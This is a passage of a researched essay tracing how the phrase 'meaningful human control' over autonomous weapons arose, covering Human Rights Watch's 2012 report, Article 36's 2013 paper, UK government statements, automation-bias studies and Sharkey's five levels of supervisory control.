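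The one disaster among the examples appears in a footnote. The USS *Vincennes*, which used the Aegis defence system, killed 290 civilians aboard Iran Air flight 655, a case that Arkin and Gubrud read differently. Human Rights Watch cited the US Defense Department's investigation, which found that stress on the crew might have played a significant role but also asked for further study of some of the system's design features. It concluded only that, whatever the cause, such systems called for great care.

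Schmitt was less cautious. He wrote that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing while the crew believed it was descending to attack, and he took this as proof that a person in the loop is no cure-all. That is a fair objection to the view that a human being protects civilians merely by being there. It is a much weaker objection to the clause about limited supervision, because the crew of the *Vincennes* had full authority over the shot and still misunderstood what was in front of them.

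Despite this evidence, *Losing Humanity* did not apply its clause to the defensive guns. It classed them as "automatic" rather than autonomous, a distinction taken from Sharkey. It also suggested that they seemed less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and shoot at munitions, though falling shrapnel can still kill people in a town, and it called for further study of the guns. The weapons that best illustrated supervision in name only therefore fell outside the category that the clause defined. A C-RAM whose operator has half a second to object looks fully autonomous when judged by its supervision but only automatic under Sharkey's distinction, and *Losing Humanity* contains no rule for choosing between the two tests.

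### The rubber stamp

The report's third footnote, attached to this clause, cites a supporter of the weapons, Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who taught in Schmitt's department. Thurnher (2012) had argued in *No One at the Controls*, published in an American military journal, that autonomous robots would be lawful in most circumstances. Human Rights Watch introduced him as noting "the importance of a meaningful override" and quoted his remarks that the robots should have some version of a human override and that oversight "would not be effective if the human operator were merely a rubber stamp".

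In Thurnher's article, the two remarks are several sentences apart and concern different things. The override would let a commander shut down or recall a robot. The remark about a rubber stamp is about hard cases, where the commander would set a limit, for example on expected civilian casualties, and the robot would have to ask a person before making any attack that exceeded it. Thurnher thought that person would need a very clear picture of the robot's situation. Attacks within the limit would need no approval.

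He offered this as prudent advice to commanders. He did not think the law required it, and he ended by urging the United States to commit itself fully to autonomous targeting. The quotation shows that even an advocate of the weapons thought a nominal approval was worthless where an approval was needed, but it does not support the idea that every attack needs one.

Human Rights Watch, not Thurnher, chose the word "meaningful" for the footnote summarizing him. Five months later, the NGO Article 36 called for meaningful human control. Asaro had already written that a person must be "meaningfully involved" in each decision to kill, so the footnote alone is weak evidence of where Article 36 found the word.

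### How much control would be enough

Human Rights Watch asked all states to agree on a binding treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and to pass national laws to the same effect. It also asked them to review, from the earliest stage, any technology that might lead to such weapons, and to publish the results. It wanted roboticists to draw up a professional code of conduct, as people working in synthetic biology and nanotechnology had done.

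*Losing Humanity* argued that the treaty should cover weapons with so little human involvement that people were effectively out of the loop. Its two examples were an operator without enough time to override the computer and a single operator in charge of dozens of aircraft. But it did not specify how much time would be enough, how many aircraft one person could supervise, what the operator would have to know, or whether being able to veto an attack could ever be as good as ordering it. According to the report, deciding where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy would take further study.

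"Losing Humanity" made its definition depend on the quality of human supervision, so its ban could not work without a standard for adequate supervision. A landmine treaty needs no such standard because it bans a recognisable object. The report used the terms human control, oversight, supervision and involvement, but did not single out any of them as what a state must guarantee. Steve Goose, director of the Arms Division at Human Rights Watch, said at the launch that human control was "essential to minimizing civilian deaths and injuries", but he also left the term undefined.

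On the day the report was published, Popular Science's *Human Rights Watch Wants An International Ban On Autonomous Killer Robots* pointed out that "fully autonomous" was difficult to define, which made the weapons hard to regulate and even harder to ban. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, welcomed the report the same day on Duck of Minerva for separating killer robots from drones and concentrating on the protection of civilians. In a comment under her post, a reader named Mark quoted Goose's sentence and objected that it was unclear "at what level that control needs to be exerted". He also predicted that an argument about civilian casualties would produce codes of ethics and cautious deployment, but no treaty. Mark was probably Gubrud, whose essay closely matches the comment.

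Carpenter replied that experienced campaigners use the part of an argument most likely to move their audience, and that Human Rights Watch had to speak in terms of human rights and humanitarian law because of its mandate. This explains the choice well but does not answer the question about the level of control.

### Schmitt's legal criticism

Schmitt's main complaint was that Human Rights Watch had confused unlawful weapons with the unlawful use of lawful ones. A rifle is lawful even if a soldier uses it to murder a civilian, while biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. He placed the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91 between these two cases. Iraq broke the law by launching them at cities, but it could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert.

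By the same reasoning, a robot that could not recognise civilians at all could be lawful if an army used it only against tanks in a remote desert, or if a navy used it only from warships on the high seas, far from any shipping route. A limited range or a programmed boundary would have to keep it there. Schmitt accepted that a robot designed to hunt people in cities would be unlawful if it could not tell civilians from fighters, but he thought lawyers could deal with such designs one by one.

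He also found it inexplicable that *Losing Humanity* had left out the rule on precautions in attack. Under Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I*, an attacker must choose the feasible means that will do civilians the least harm without giving up military advantage. An army could therefore not lawfully use an autonomous weapon if another available weapon would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. And if the autonomous weapon were the less harmful one, a ban would force the army to do civilians more harm. The report does omit the rule, and this is his best point, though the protection the rule gives civilians depends on the attacker's honest estimate of how a new machine will behave.

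On proportionality, Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to be able to assess military advantage reliably any time soon. He wrote that "the key is human interaction with the system" and proposed that people make the assessment in advance. They would program a cautious maximum of civilian harm for a target such as one tank, and the robot could raise that limit if it found a concentration of tanks. People would also set the degree of doubt at which the robot must not fire.

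Schmitt also relied on human judgment to make the weapons lawful, but he accepted that people could exercise it before launch, when they decided on the area, the kind of target and the acceptable risk. Human Rights Watch feared that the situation could change after launch, for example if a school bus drove into the area, and nobody would be able to reconsider. Much of their legal disagreement is about whether a decision made beforehand is still good enough at the moment of attack.

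They also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that the weapons did not yet exist. Schmitt thought it irresponsible to ban something whose benefits nobody could yet estimate. He saw only one recent precedent, the ban on blinding lasers, and thought armies had lost little by it because lasers that dazzle temporarily do much the same job. Goose had already argued at the launch that governments become harder to persuade once they have invested in a weapon.

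Schmitt also raised the problem that worried Gubrud, which was that weapons unable to comply with the law would already be illegal, even without a treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher developed the criticism in a longer article, *Out of the Loop*, later in 2013. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic seem not to have answered it point by point. Instead, they published further papers, listed in Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019). These included *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons*, from November 2013, and a 38-page paper on the obstacles to holding anyone accountable under criminal or civil law. The argument about distinction is still open. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), critics still hold that the technical character of the weapons makes them unlawful, however well commanders use them.

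## How Article 36 arrived at the phrase in April 2013

Human Rights Watch had not settled how much a person must supervise a weapon for it not to count as fully autonomous. Five months later, the NGO Article 36 named this missing standard "meaningful human control". Its staff came to the question differently, first through their work on landmines and then through an argument with the British government about a minister's promise.

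### From landmines to robots

*Ban autonomous armed robots*, which Bolton, Nash and Moyes published in March 2012, compared armed robots to landmines. By that comparison, a weapon's sophistication hardly matters. They objected to "killing by machine" and wanted one red line for everything from anti-vehicle mines, which no treaty bans outright, to the most complex systems under development, though they conceded that missile defence might need separate thought. They also named Sharkey, Asaro, Sparrow and Altmann of ICRAC as the people who had urged governments to take up the subject, so Article 36 was open about ICRAC's influence from the start.

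The text ended with the claims that machines should not decide to kill or injure, and that telling soldiers from civilians is a job for human beings, "even if at times it will be imperfect". It contained no demand for human control as such, but the NGO had already taken the position that machines should not make these decisions even if they were more accurate than people.

Later that month Article 36 wrote about anti-vehicle mines for the CCW, whose member states were taking up the subject again. *Anti-vehicle mines, victim-activation and automated weapons* (2012) argued that a mine can avoid harming civilians only if its trigger does not respond to them or if somebody keeps them away. A vehicle's weight is a very poor indicator of whether it is military. Nobody had made clear how easily the heat of a civilian lorry could set off shells such as the SMArt 155, which search for armoured vehicles.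 CCW states had mostly relied on keeping civilians away, and they had accepted doing so imperfectly, weighing the risk against military need.

Article 36 worried that a state that accepted this reasoning for mines could also accept armed vehicles that roamed about hitting military and civilian traffic at random, provided it had judged the whole deployment proportionate. Nobody would need to be "in the loop in relation to a specific attack". So Article 36 was already thinking about individual attacks a year before it called for meaningful human control over them.

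When Article 36 looked back on 2012 in *Killer robots debate gets serious*, it had read both *Losing Humanity* and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy. It praised *Losing Humanity*, the Human Rights Watch report, as the first detailed case against the weapons by a civil society organisation. It also warned that tying opposition too closely to claims about what robots could or could not do in future "may be unwise". Gubrud gave the same advice. The warning fits awkwardly with the praise, because *Losing Humanity* had relied on such claims for most of its legal case. Article 36 wanted the debate to include non-lethal force and simple systems, which might be just as troubling and would arrive sooner.

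Article 36 was less enthusiastic about the Pentagon's directive, which required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It complained that this did not rule out autonomous weapons. The word "appropriate" was flexible enough to keep the government's options open. A few months later, a British minister made a promise without any such qualifier.

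### The promise and the doctrine note

On 26 March 2013, Lord Harris of Haringey asked in the House of Lords about the government's policy on autonomous weapons. According to the official record, Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013), the defence minister Lord Astor of Hever replied that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and that they were unlikely to exist for many years, if ever. He said a few naval defences could run in automatic mode, but "there would always be naval personnel involved in setting the parameters".

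Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Royal Navy, saw considerable merit in autonomous defences against missiles and torpedoes, and asked whether Britain had stopped developing them. Astor replied that an automatic system is like a car's gearbox, which changes gear at a certain speed in the same way every time. A fully autonomous system, he said, would make high-level decisions from very complex inputs, and its behaviour might not be predictable in detail. But he said that weapons "will always—always—be under human control".

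The promise sounded absolute, but in the same few minutes Astor had described the human part in running an automatic gun as setting the parameters. If that was enough to keep the promise, an autonomous weapon could be used without breaking it, because somebody has to tell such a weapon where to go and what to look for.

The Ministry of Defence had described a weapon of this sort in *JDN 2/11* (2011), a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft. Its hypothetical aircraft searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises an attack. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors without asking anyone. This would be "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the principles of the law of war and the attack satisfied the rules of engagement.

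The rest of the note is more cautious than that passage. The officials thought distinction and proportionality would be particularly hard for a machine, and reported a consensus that the necessary artificial intelligence was five to fifteen years away. They said the ministry did not intend to develop systems without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons. They expected the legally responsible person to supervise long and complex missions throughout, though the data link need not be continuous. They observed that a human in the loop had until then been a legal requirement, "which we now see being eroded", and asked whether everyone was already on an involuntary journey towards "a Terminator-like reality". A footnote gives ICRAC as an example of those who wanted a ban.

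The note was not settled policy either. Shields explained in *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, a review of the note for the Royal Air Force's journal, that the ministry staffs such notes less rigorously than formal doctrine and may publish them to focus a debate. Article 36 was therefore about to contrast a minister's emphatic promise with a discussion document. The comparison was still reasonable, because the promise was a statement of policy and the note contained an opinion about the law. If the opinion was right, a later government could drop the policy without breaking any rule.

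### The paper of 19 April 2013

Article 36 posted *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* on its website three and a half weeks after Astor spoke. The NGO welcomed his promise as a positive basis for discussion and asked what it excluded. Nobody envisaged a fully autonomous weapon operating unless a human had set some of its mission parameters, the NGO wrote, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control".

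"Human control" covers an officer who studies a target and orders a strike, but it can also be stretched to cover one who enters a search area and a type of target and then hears nothing until the aircraft returns. To get a commitment that covered only the first officer, Article 36 had to qualify the minister's words with "meaningful".

Article 36 did not explain why it chose the word "meaningful". The best clue is in the introduction to its April 2013 paper, which warned that British policy needed more detail if it was not to be "so ambiguous as to be meaningless". This wording suggests that Article 36 wanted a meaningful commitment from ministers as much as meaningful control, though that is an inference.

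The reasons the NGO gave later are somewhat different. In a background paper for a talk that Moyes gave to the CCW, Article 36 (2016) started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. It concluded that the control had to be substantial, and used "meaningful" to mark that threshold. It admitted that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would have left the same question open. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context and "effective" on outcomes, and because it "implies human meaning rather than something administrative, technical or bureaucratic".

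The unthinking button-presser is close to Asaro's "automaton", but he does not appear in the paper of 2013. The person in that paper is the one who sets the parameters beforehand. These two people fall short in opposite ways, since one understands the plan and takes no part in the attack, while the other takes part and understands nothing. The explanation of 2016 may therefore be tidier than the thinking that produced the phrase. The requirements that the NGO listed in 2013 do rule out both of them:

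- **Information.** The operator, and others who plan the attack, need adequate information about the target area, about why anything in it has been suggested as a target, about the aims of the mission, and about the immediate and longer-term effects the weapon will have there.
- **Action.** A human operator has to take a positive action to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

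Article 36 wrote that there might be further requirements. Its three requirements overlap with what Asaro had asked for the previous summer, but it left out his demand for training and added one for positive action. The addition matters because it excludes weapons whose operator can only veto an attack, where saying nothing counts as consent. Accountability is the least developed of the three, as Article 36 did not specify whom the operator must answer to or what should happen when nobody could have foreseen the outcome.

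Whether human control is meaningful depends on what counts as one attack. If switching on an automatic gun at dusk counts as starting a single attack, that one positive action covers the whole night. Article 36 recognized this problem and wrote that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out several attacks that each need timely consideration of the target, the context and the effects.

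Much of the paper concerns weapons that were already in service. Ministry officials had written that some autonomy was "probably achievable now" where targets are easy to distinguish and little else is around, citing data from Brimstone and ALARM, two British missiles that find vehicles and radars. The NGO thought autonomy would probably arrive this way, with officials accepting certain "indicators" as the sign of a valid target in a controlled setting, and nothing then stopping them from accepting looser indicators or less controlled settings.

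Article 36 acknowledged that anti-missile guns on ships and shells with sensors already worked on this principle. The argument that they were lawful was that the operator knows what the sensor responds to and controls where and for how long it operates. Article 36 did not reject that argument, but asked the ministry to define the limits that would make it true. This was more practical than its position a year earlier, when it wanted a single red line covering everything from anti-vehicle mines to the most complex systems.

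The paper also made an argument that did not depend on its ethical views. British lawyers review new weapons before the forces acquire them, and the government does not publish the reviews. If British policy required human involvement, those lawyers needed a definition of it to test weapons against. If ministers could not supply one, it was hard to see how the reviews could work. The government could have answered that the lawyers test weapons against the law and leave policy to ministers, but Article 36 would then have wanted to know who checked weapons against the policy.

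The paper ended by calling for a treaty to make the requirement explicit, since the existing rules contain no such words.

### The freedom to break the law

The NGO followed its own advice not to rely on what robots cannot do. It called the ministry's view of the law naive and objected above all to the remark that distinction and proportionality are problems "difficult for a machine to solve", because this implies that a solution exists. In an endnote, the NGO argued, as Sharkey and Asaro had, that proportionality has no solution. It said that individual people have to make a moral decision while lawyers and states disagree about the rule, and that the law develops as people argue over these decisions and respond to them.

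The NGO goes on to argue in the endnote that the rules get their authority from people repeatedly choosing to comply when they could violate them, as some do. A machine programmed to follow the rules makes no such choice. To put it in a soldier's position, a designer would have to leave it free to commit war crimes, and the NGO thought it unlikely that anyone would argue for deploying such a machine. Handing these judgments to machines would therefore change the nature of the law, however well the machines performed.

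This goes further than Asaro, who held that the law requires deliberation but not that its force comes from the freedom to disobey. Article 36 called repeated compliance the basis of customary law, but customary law grows from the practice of states that regard themselves as bound, and a soldier's choices count only as part of what his state does. Another objection is that a civilian in the target area presumably cares more about surviving than about whether the attacker was free to kill her, as Arkin's project assumed.

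The most serious objection is that a commander who launches an autonomous weapon still makes a free choice. She can send it into a crowded market or keep it on the ground, and her choice upholds or violates the law like any other commander's. Schmitt had made a similar point to Human Rights Watch. So the argument shows that a machine cannot replace a person as the one who obeys the law, but not that the person must make a new choice for every attack. Article 36 needed its claim about individual attacks to reach that second conclusion.

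### What the government answered

The first reply came in Geneva on 30 May 2013, when the UN Human Rights Council was considering Heyns's report. According to Article 36's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013), British diplomats told the Council that existing rules were sufficient and that Britain did not support a ban. Nash called it "meaningless and even disingenuous" to take this position when neither the public nor Parliament had debated the subject.

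Parliament debated the weapons late in the evening of 17 June 2013 (Hansard 2013). Nia Griffith, a Labour MP and vice-chair of a parliamentary group on weapons and the protection of civilians, had secured the short debate and sent her speech in advance to Alistair Burt, the Foreign Office minister. Burt repeated Astor's promise and strengthened it, calling human control "an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority and of accountability". He accepted Griffith's definition of the weapons. She had written that robots might never be able to meet the requirements of the law, and he told her that "they will not".

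Paul Flynn, another Labour MP, then asked how a fully autonomous weapon differed from a naval weapon that worked without human intervention once its parameters were set. Burt said he had discussed this with officials, and that "it is the setting of the parameters that is the human element". He said an operator did not need to press a button each time the system fired at an incoming missile, and that fully autonomous weapons were "a step beyond".

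The NGO had called this answer insufficient in April. Burt was describing a gun that shoots at missiles, and he did not claim that setting the parameters would be enough for a weapon that seeks out people. But he described no other human role, so he gave no way to distinguish the two kinds of weapon. Asked by Griffith what level of control was sufficient, he promised "an appropriate level of command authority and control" over the choice of targets, repeating the Pentagon's adjective without saying what level that was.

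Burt refused a moratorium. He said Britain had no plans to develop the weapons, but nobody could predict how the technology would change and it would be wrong to deny the armed forces legitimate capabilities, so the government reserved the right to develop and use such weapons within the law. Article 36's response emphasized his words "they will not", which it considered a much stronger barrier than the position taken in Geneva. It also noted that Burt had elsewhere said the Geneva Conventions were sufficient to "regulate" the weapons, and asked whether he meant that the law prohibited them or governed their use, since it could hardly do both.

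A letter from Burt the same month repeated most of this. Article 36's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots* said the NGO would keep pressing the government to publish the level of human control it considered sufficient. By November, Article 36 was using the promise as a diplomatic argument. When the CCW agreed to take up the subject, Amnesty International UK's *States take first step towards curbing threat of killer robots* quoted Nash telling reporters that the British government "agrees with us that weapons must always be under human control" and that the UN process now had to define what this meant.

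The government cautiously took up the phrase itself a year later. Lord West had asked about "meaningful human involvement" in drone operations. Lord Astor's answer of 17 November 2014, in UK Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014), referred instead to "meaningful human control", which he called an emergent concept that Britain was mindful of and working to define. Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* reports the rest of his answer, that a human assessed every target and authorised every weapons release in British operations, including those using Phalanx, a naval gun. Seventeen months earlier, Burt had said that nobody needed to press the button for each shot of a naval defence system. The statements are compatible if one authorisation can cover a burst of firing at several missiles, but that again raises the question of what counts as one attack.

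British policy has not moved very far since. Philip Hammond, Foreign Secretary from 2014 to 2016, agreed that the government should reflect on how to develop and express its policy, but UNA-UK was disappointed that the government remained unconvinced by the principle. In May 2016 the Foreign Office was still promising that weapons would "always be under human control", in a letter reproduced in Article 36's *UK should clarify policy, support new law on autonomous weapons* (2016). In July 2018 Article 36 was still asking what kind of control, in *Shifting definitions* (2018). The Ministry of Defence has withdrawn the doctrine note containing the "entirely legal" passage. It has since withdrawn that note's replacement, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, in favour of its general doctrine on air power.

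The ministry's wording had become more specific by 2023, when a member of a House of Lords committee examining AI in weapons read out its statement that there remained a need for "a conscious, accountable human actor" to be satisfied that a decision met the legal requirements. Moyes, who was giving evidence, replied that he did not feel "a million miles away from UK officials" (House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He differed from them mainly in wanting international rules. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) reported the committee's conclusion that the government must embed human control at every stage from design to deployment. The ministry's wording addresses part of the NGO's old question by requiring an accountable person to be satisfied that a decision is lawful, but it doesn't specify whether that person may do this once, before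 launch, for everything the weapon then does.

### Who coined the phrase

Most accounts credit Article 36 with the phrase, and few name a person. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that Article 36 had coined the term, and cited the April 2013 paper. Moyes was among the experts at the meeting behind that study, so it is not wholly independent of the NGO. In 2016 the NGO also credited itself, rather than Moyes, in the paper for his own talk. CNAS (2015), an American think tank, attributed the phrase only to "some proponents of a ban".

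Heather Roff, an American researcher who began working with Moyes on the concept in 2014, credits him with coining the phrase in 2013. Writing in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, shortly after a 2024 conference in Vienna, she added that in private he called it a "political concept", designed to bring states to the negotiating table. Roff knew him well and had no obvious reason to flatter him, since she complains in the article about what became of the idea. The April 2013 paper has no named author, and the only name on its web page is that of Laura Boillot, a colleague at the NGO, who may just have posted it. Moyes is the most likely author of the phrase, but the attribution rests on Roff's account alone, and she was not yet working with him when it was coined.

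Several later writers have the origin slightly wrong. *Meaningful Human Control* (2022) traces the term to a report that the NGO published in 2014. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the legal scholar Masoud Zamani correctly starts from the 2013 paper but says the term echoes the treaty article on weapons reviews, apparently because the NGO shares its name. He also counts Roff among the contributors to that early work. The paper does mention reviews, but the NGO asked for a new rule because it thought the existing ones did not require meaningful human control.

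Gubrud used the words "meaningful human control" in passing in November 2012, in his essay on ICRAC's website. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* is therefore wrong to say that the term "first appeared" in the 2013 paper, if it means the words themselves. Nobody who credits Article 36 seems to have noticed Gubrud's use, or to have searched far outside the debate on weapons. UNIDIR traced the shorter "human control" back to ICRAC's Berlin Statement of 2010 and went no further. Engineers had been writing for decades about how much control people keep over automated machines, and it would not be surprising if one of them had used the same phrase. Article 36 coined it only in the narrow sense that it was the first known to turn the words into a demand, which applied to each individual attack and came with conditions for meeting it.

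Article 36 could have got the words from Gubrud. The April paper states that Article 36's staff were part of ICRAC, so Gubrud, Asaro and Sharkey were fellow members. Asaro's article and *Losing Humanity* had also used "meaningful" or "meaningfully" to describe the human part in an attack, and Article 36 had certainly read *Losing Humanity*. Any of these could have left the word in someone's memory. The Pentagon's formula could also have been an influence, since it too has a qualifier followed by a human faculty "over" the use of force.

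None of this is evidence of borrowing. The paper cites neither *Losing Humanity* nor Asaro, and it doesn't mention a scale of levels of control like the one Sharkey later proposed. These omissions prove little either way, because its endnotes cite no scholars or campaigners at all, not even those the NGO had named the year before. They cite only British official documents, parliamentary answers, manufacturers' web pages and two Wikipedia entries on weapons. The paper was written to hold ministers to their own words, so it did not need to quote anyone else.

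The origin of "human control" is easier to trace than that of "meaningful". Moyes and Nash had already used "human control" in their 2012 article on framing, so they did not learn the expression from Astor, but the paper is built around it because of his promise. The paper quotes him, criticises the gap he left and fills it by adding the word "meaningful".

For at least a few days, only Article 36 seems to have used the phrase. On 23 April 2013, Article 36 (2013) and ten other organisations, including Amnesty International UK, Human Rights Watch UK and ICRAC, wrote to the Prime Minister, David Cameron, on Article 36's letterhead. The signatories, including Nash and Sharkey, asked for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons but did not mention meaningful human control.

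## What "meaningful" was meant to exclude: Sharkey's levels of control

In November 2013, seven months after it first used the phrase "meaningful human control", the NGO Article 36 explained what it wanted the word "meaningful" to exclude. Its memorandum *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, written for CCW delegates meeting in Geneva to decide whether to take up autonomous weapons, offered two premises. The first was that no state is likely to defend a weapon under no human control at all, such as one that roams at will and kills people without reporting back. The second was that having a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop does not ensure meaningful control, because that person might simply press a fire button every time a light came on, knowing nothing else.

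If both premises are right, states already agree that weapons need some human control and only have to settle how much. Article 36 put that question to the delegates but, as Roff and Moyes later wrote, deliberately left the details open to encourage discussion and agreement. In its *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014), Article 36 repeated both points and asked states what they meant by the "meaningful", "adequate" or "sufficient" control they had begun to talk about.

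The memorandum also cites Asaro's 2012 article, but for a different point, that the parts of an autonomous weapon may be far apart. Someone at the NGO had therefore read Asaro by November 2013. His "automaton" is a plausible source for the example, though this does not show that he influenced the phrase "meaningful human control".

The example is easy to accept because the person knows nothing about the target. Real operators usually know something about it and have the authority to refuse. Noel Sharkey, by then chairman of ICRAC, tried to explain why even these operators may not be deciding anything.

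### Automatic reasoning and automation bias

Sharkey's explanation relies on a distinction in psychology between two kinds of reasoning, which he summarised in his short 2018 guide, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. Automatic reasoning is fast, and people use it for routine or practised tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberative reasoning is slow, and people need it for decisions such as those in diplomacy. It takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls the two kinds "System 1" and "System 2" in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Automatic reasoning starts first, and a person can override it only with attention to spare.

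Sharkey listed four weaknesses of automatic reasoning that matter when someone is choosing targets:

- It suppresses doubt, so that something that might be a legitimate target looks like a certain one.
- It invents causes and intentions. People loading muck rakes onto a truck may seem to be loading rifles.
- It favours whatever someone, or some machine, has just suggested.
- It ignores evidence that is missing. A man firing a rifle looks hostile until somebody looks around and sees the wolf that is hunting his goats.

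Automation bias, which Human Rights Watch had linked to C-RAM's operators, is the readiness to accept a machine's suggestion. The psychologist Linda Skitka measured it for NASA in an experiment reported in *Automation*. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. A hundred events during the flights required them to press a button. Half of the students had a computer aid that told them when to press and which button. Skitka's team warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the other instruments were always right.

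The aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave wrong instructions for six other events, even though the instruments contradicted them, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, because it was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Telling operators that a machine makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough, since these students knew it did and followed its wrong instructions anyway.

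The engineer Mary Cummings applied such findings to weapons. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, wrote that the students in this experiment "almost always" followed the wrong instructions. That is an exaggeration. Of the 40 students, 39 followed a wrong instruction at least once, but on average they followed about two in three of them. Cummings also described a later experiment by Skitka's group in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Automation bias seems to depend partly on the conditions in which people work.

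Two recent experiments on military tasks had very different results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people through a simulated drone operation, having reminded them that mistakes could kill children. Each person saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the person had to say which it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the person could answer again before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 72% to 54%, close to chance.

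Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found people much harder to mislead. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

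In the easier rounds, where the picture contained everything needed to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9%, including trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate that cadets followed its advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of all trials. Kahn and her colleagues conceded that some of these people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

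The two studies most likely differ because the cadets could look at the wings again, while the people in the drone experiment had only a fading memory. People seem to defer to a machine mostly when they cannot check it. Skitka's students could have checked, but they were also steering with a joystick. These findings fit Sharkey's view that an operator needs information and time, but they give less support to the idea that approving a machine's suggestion is always meaningless.

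Operators' reports of their own independence are weak evidence either way. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on moral decisions in war, none of the participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. Skitka's students also had doubts about their aid.

### The five levels

Sharkey used this research to build a scale, which he first published with Maya Brehm, who worked in Geneva as a consultant for the NGO Article 36. *Losing control of our humanity* (Sharkey and Brehm, 2014) described five kinds of "supervisory control", an engineering term for a person directing or monitoring a machine that does part of the work itself.

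One case shows how the five levels differ. Suppose a drone films four men loading long, thin objects onto a truck outside a village. The objects are muck rakes, but the picture is too unclear to show this.

1. *A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack.* An officer watches the film, wonders what the men are doing, and asks someone who knows the village. She learns that it is a farm and leaves them alone.
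2. *A program offers a list of targets and a person chooses among them.* The program marks the truck, an armoured car and a fuel store. The officer has to decide which to attack, and also whether any of them is a lawful target. If the truck is at the top of a ranked list and she is busy, she may never get to the second question.
3. *A program selects the target and a person must approve it.* The officer sees only the truck and a request for permission to fire. The screen shows her what the program noticed, which is four men and some long objects. To refuse, she has to think of an explanation that the program has not offered.
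4. *A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.* The missile will launch in ten seconds unless the officer stops it. If she is still unsure after ten seconds, the men die.
5. *A program selects the target and attacks without a person taking part.* The officer finds out about the truck afterwards, if at all.

Sharkey and Brehm accepted the first level if the officer had what they called "engaged human control". She had to fully understand the situation in the target area at the time of the attack and be able to respond to any changes since it was planned. She also had to think actively about the attack, have time to weigh whether it was necessary and whom it might harm, and be able to stop it quickly. They thought the second level might be acceptable if it met the same requirements.

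They rejected the fourth level, a time-limited veto, because it leaves operators no time for doubt and reverses a legal presumption. International humanitarian law requires soldiers who are in doubt to treat a person as a civilian, but at this level doubt leads to an attack. Sharkey's later example was the US Army's Patriot missile system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. According to Cummings, the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice, and they had confusing displays and too little training. Both she and Sharkey misdated the incidents to 2004.

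### Where the scale came from

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation. *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, by Cummings and Guerlain, reproduced a version that other researchers had revised in 1998. At its sixth level the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Sharkey's fourth level gives the human a "restricted time to veto". He referred only generally to research on supervisory control, but the shared wording leaves little doubt that he derived his scale from the ten-level one.

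Sharkey merged four of the engineers' levels into one, because in all four the machine has attacked without a human decision. The engineers had separated them by whether the computer always informs people, informs them when asked, informs them when it decides to, or ignores them. He also described each level by what the person does, whereas the engineers had described what the computer does. He argued that this made it easier to identify the chain of command and the person responsible.

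The engineers did not rank their levels from good to bad. Cummings and Guerlain, who were helping design the controls for a new Tomahawk cruise missile, thought the seventh level ideal for working out which missiles had enough fuel and the right warhead, a dull search that would overwhelm a person. They wanted far less automation for choosing among those missiles. Sharkey applied his scale only to decisions about whether to attack a particular target, and concluded that some levels were unacceptable for those decisions.

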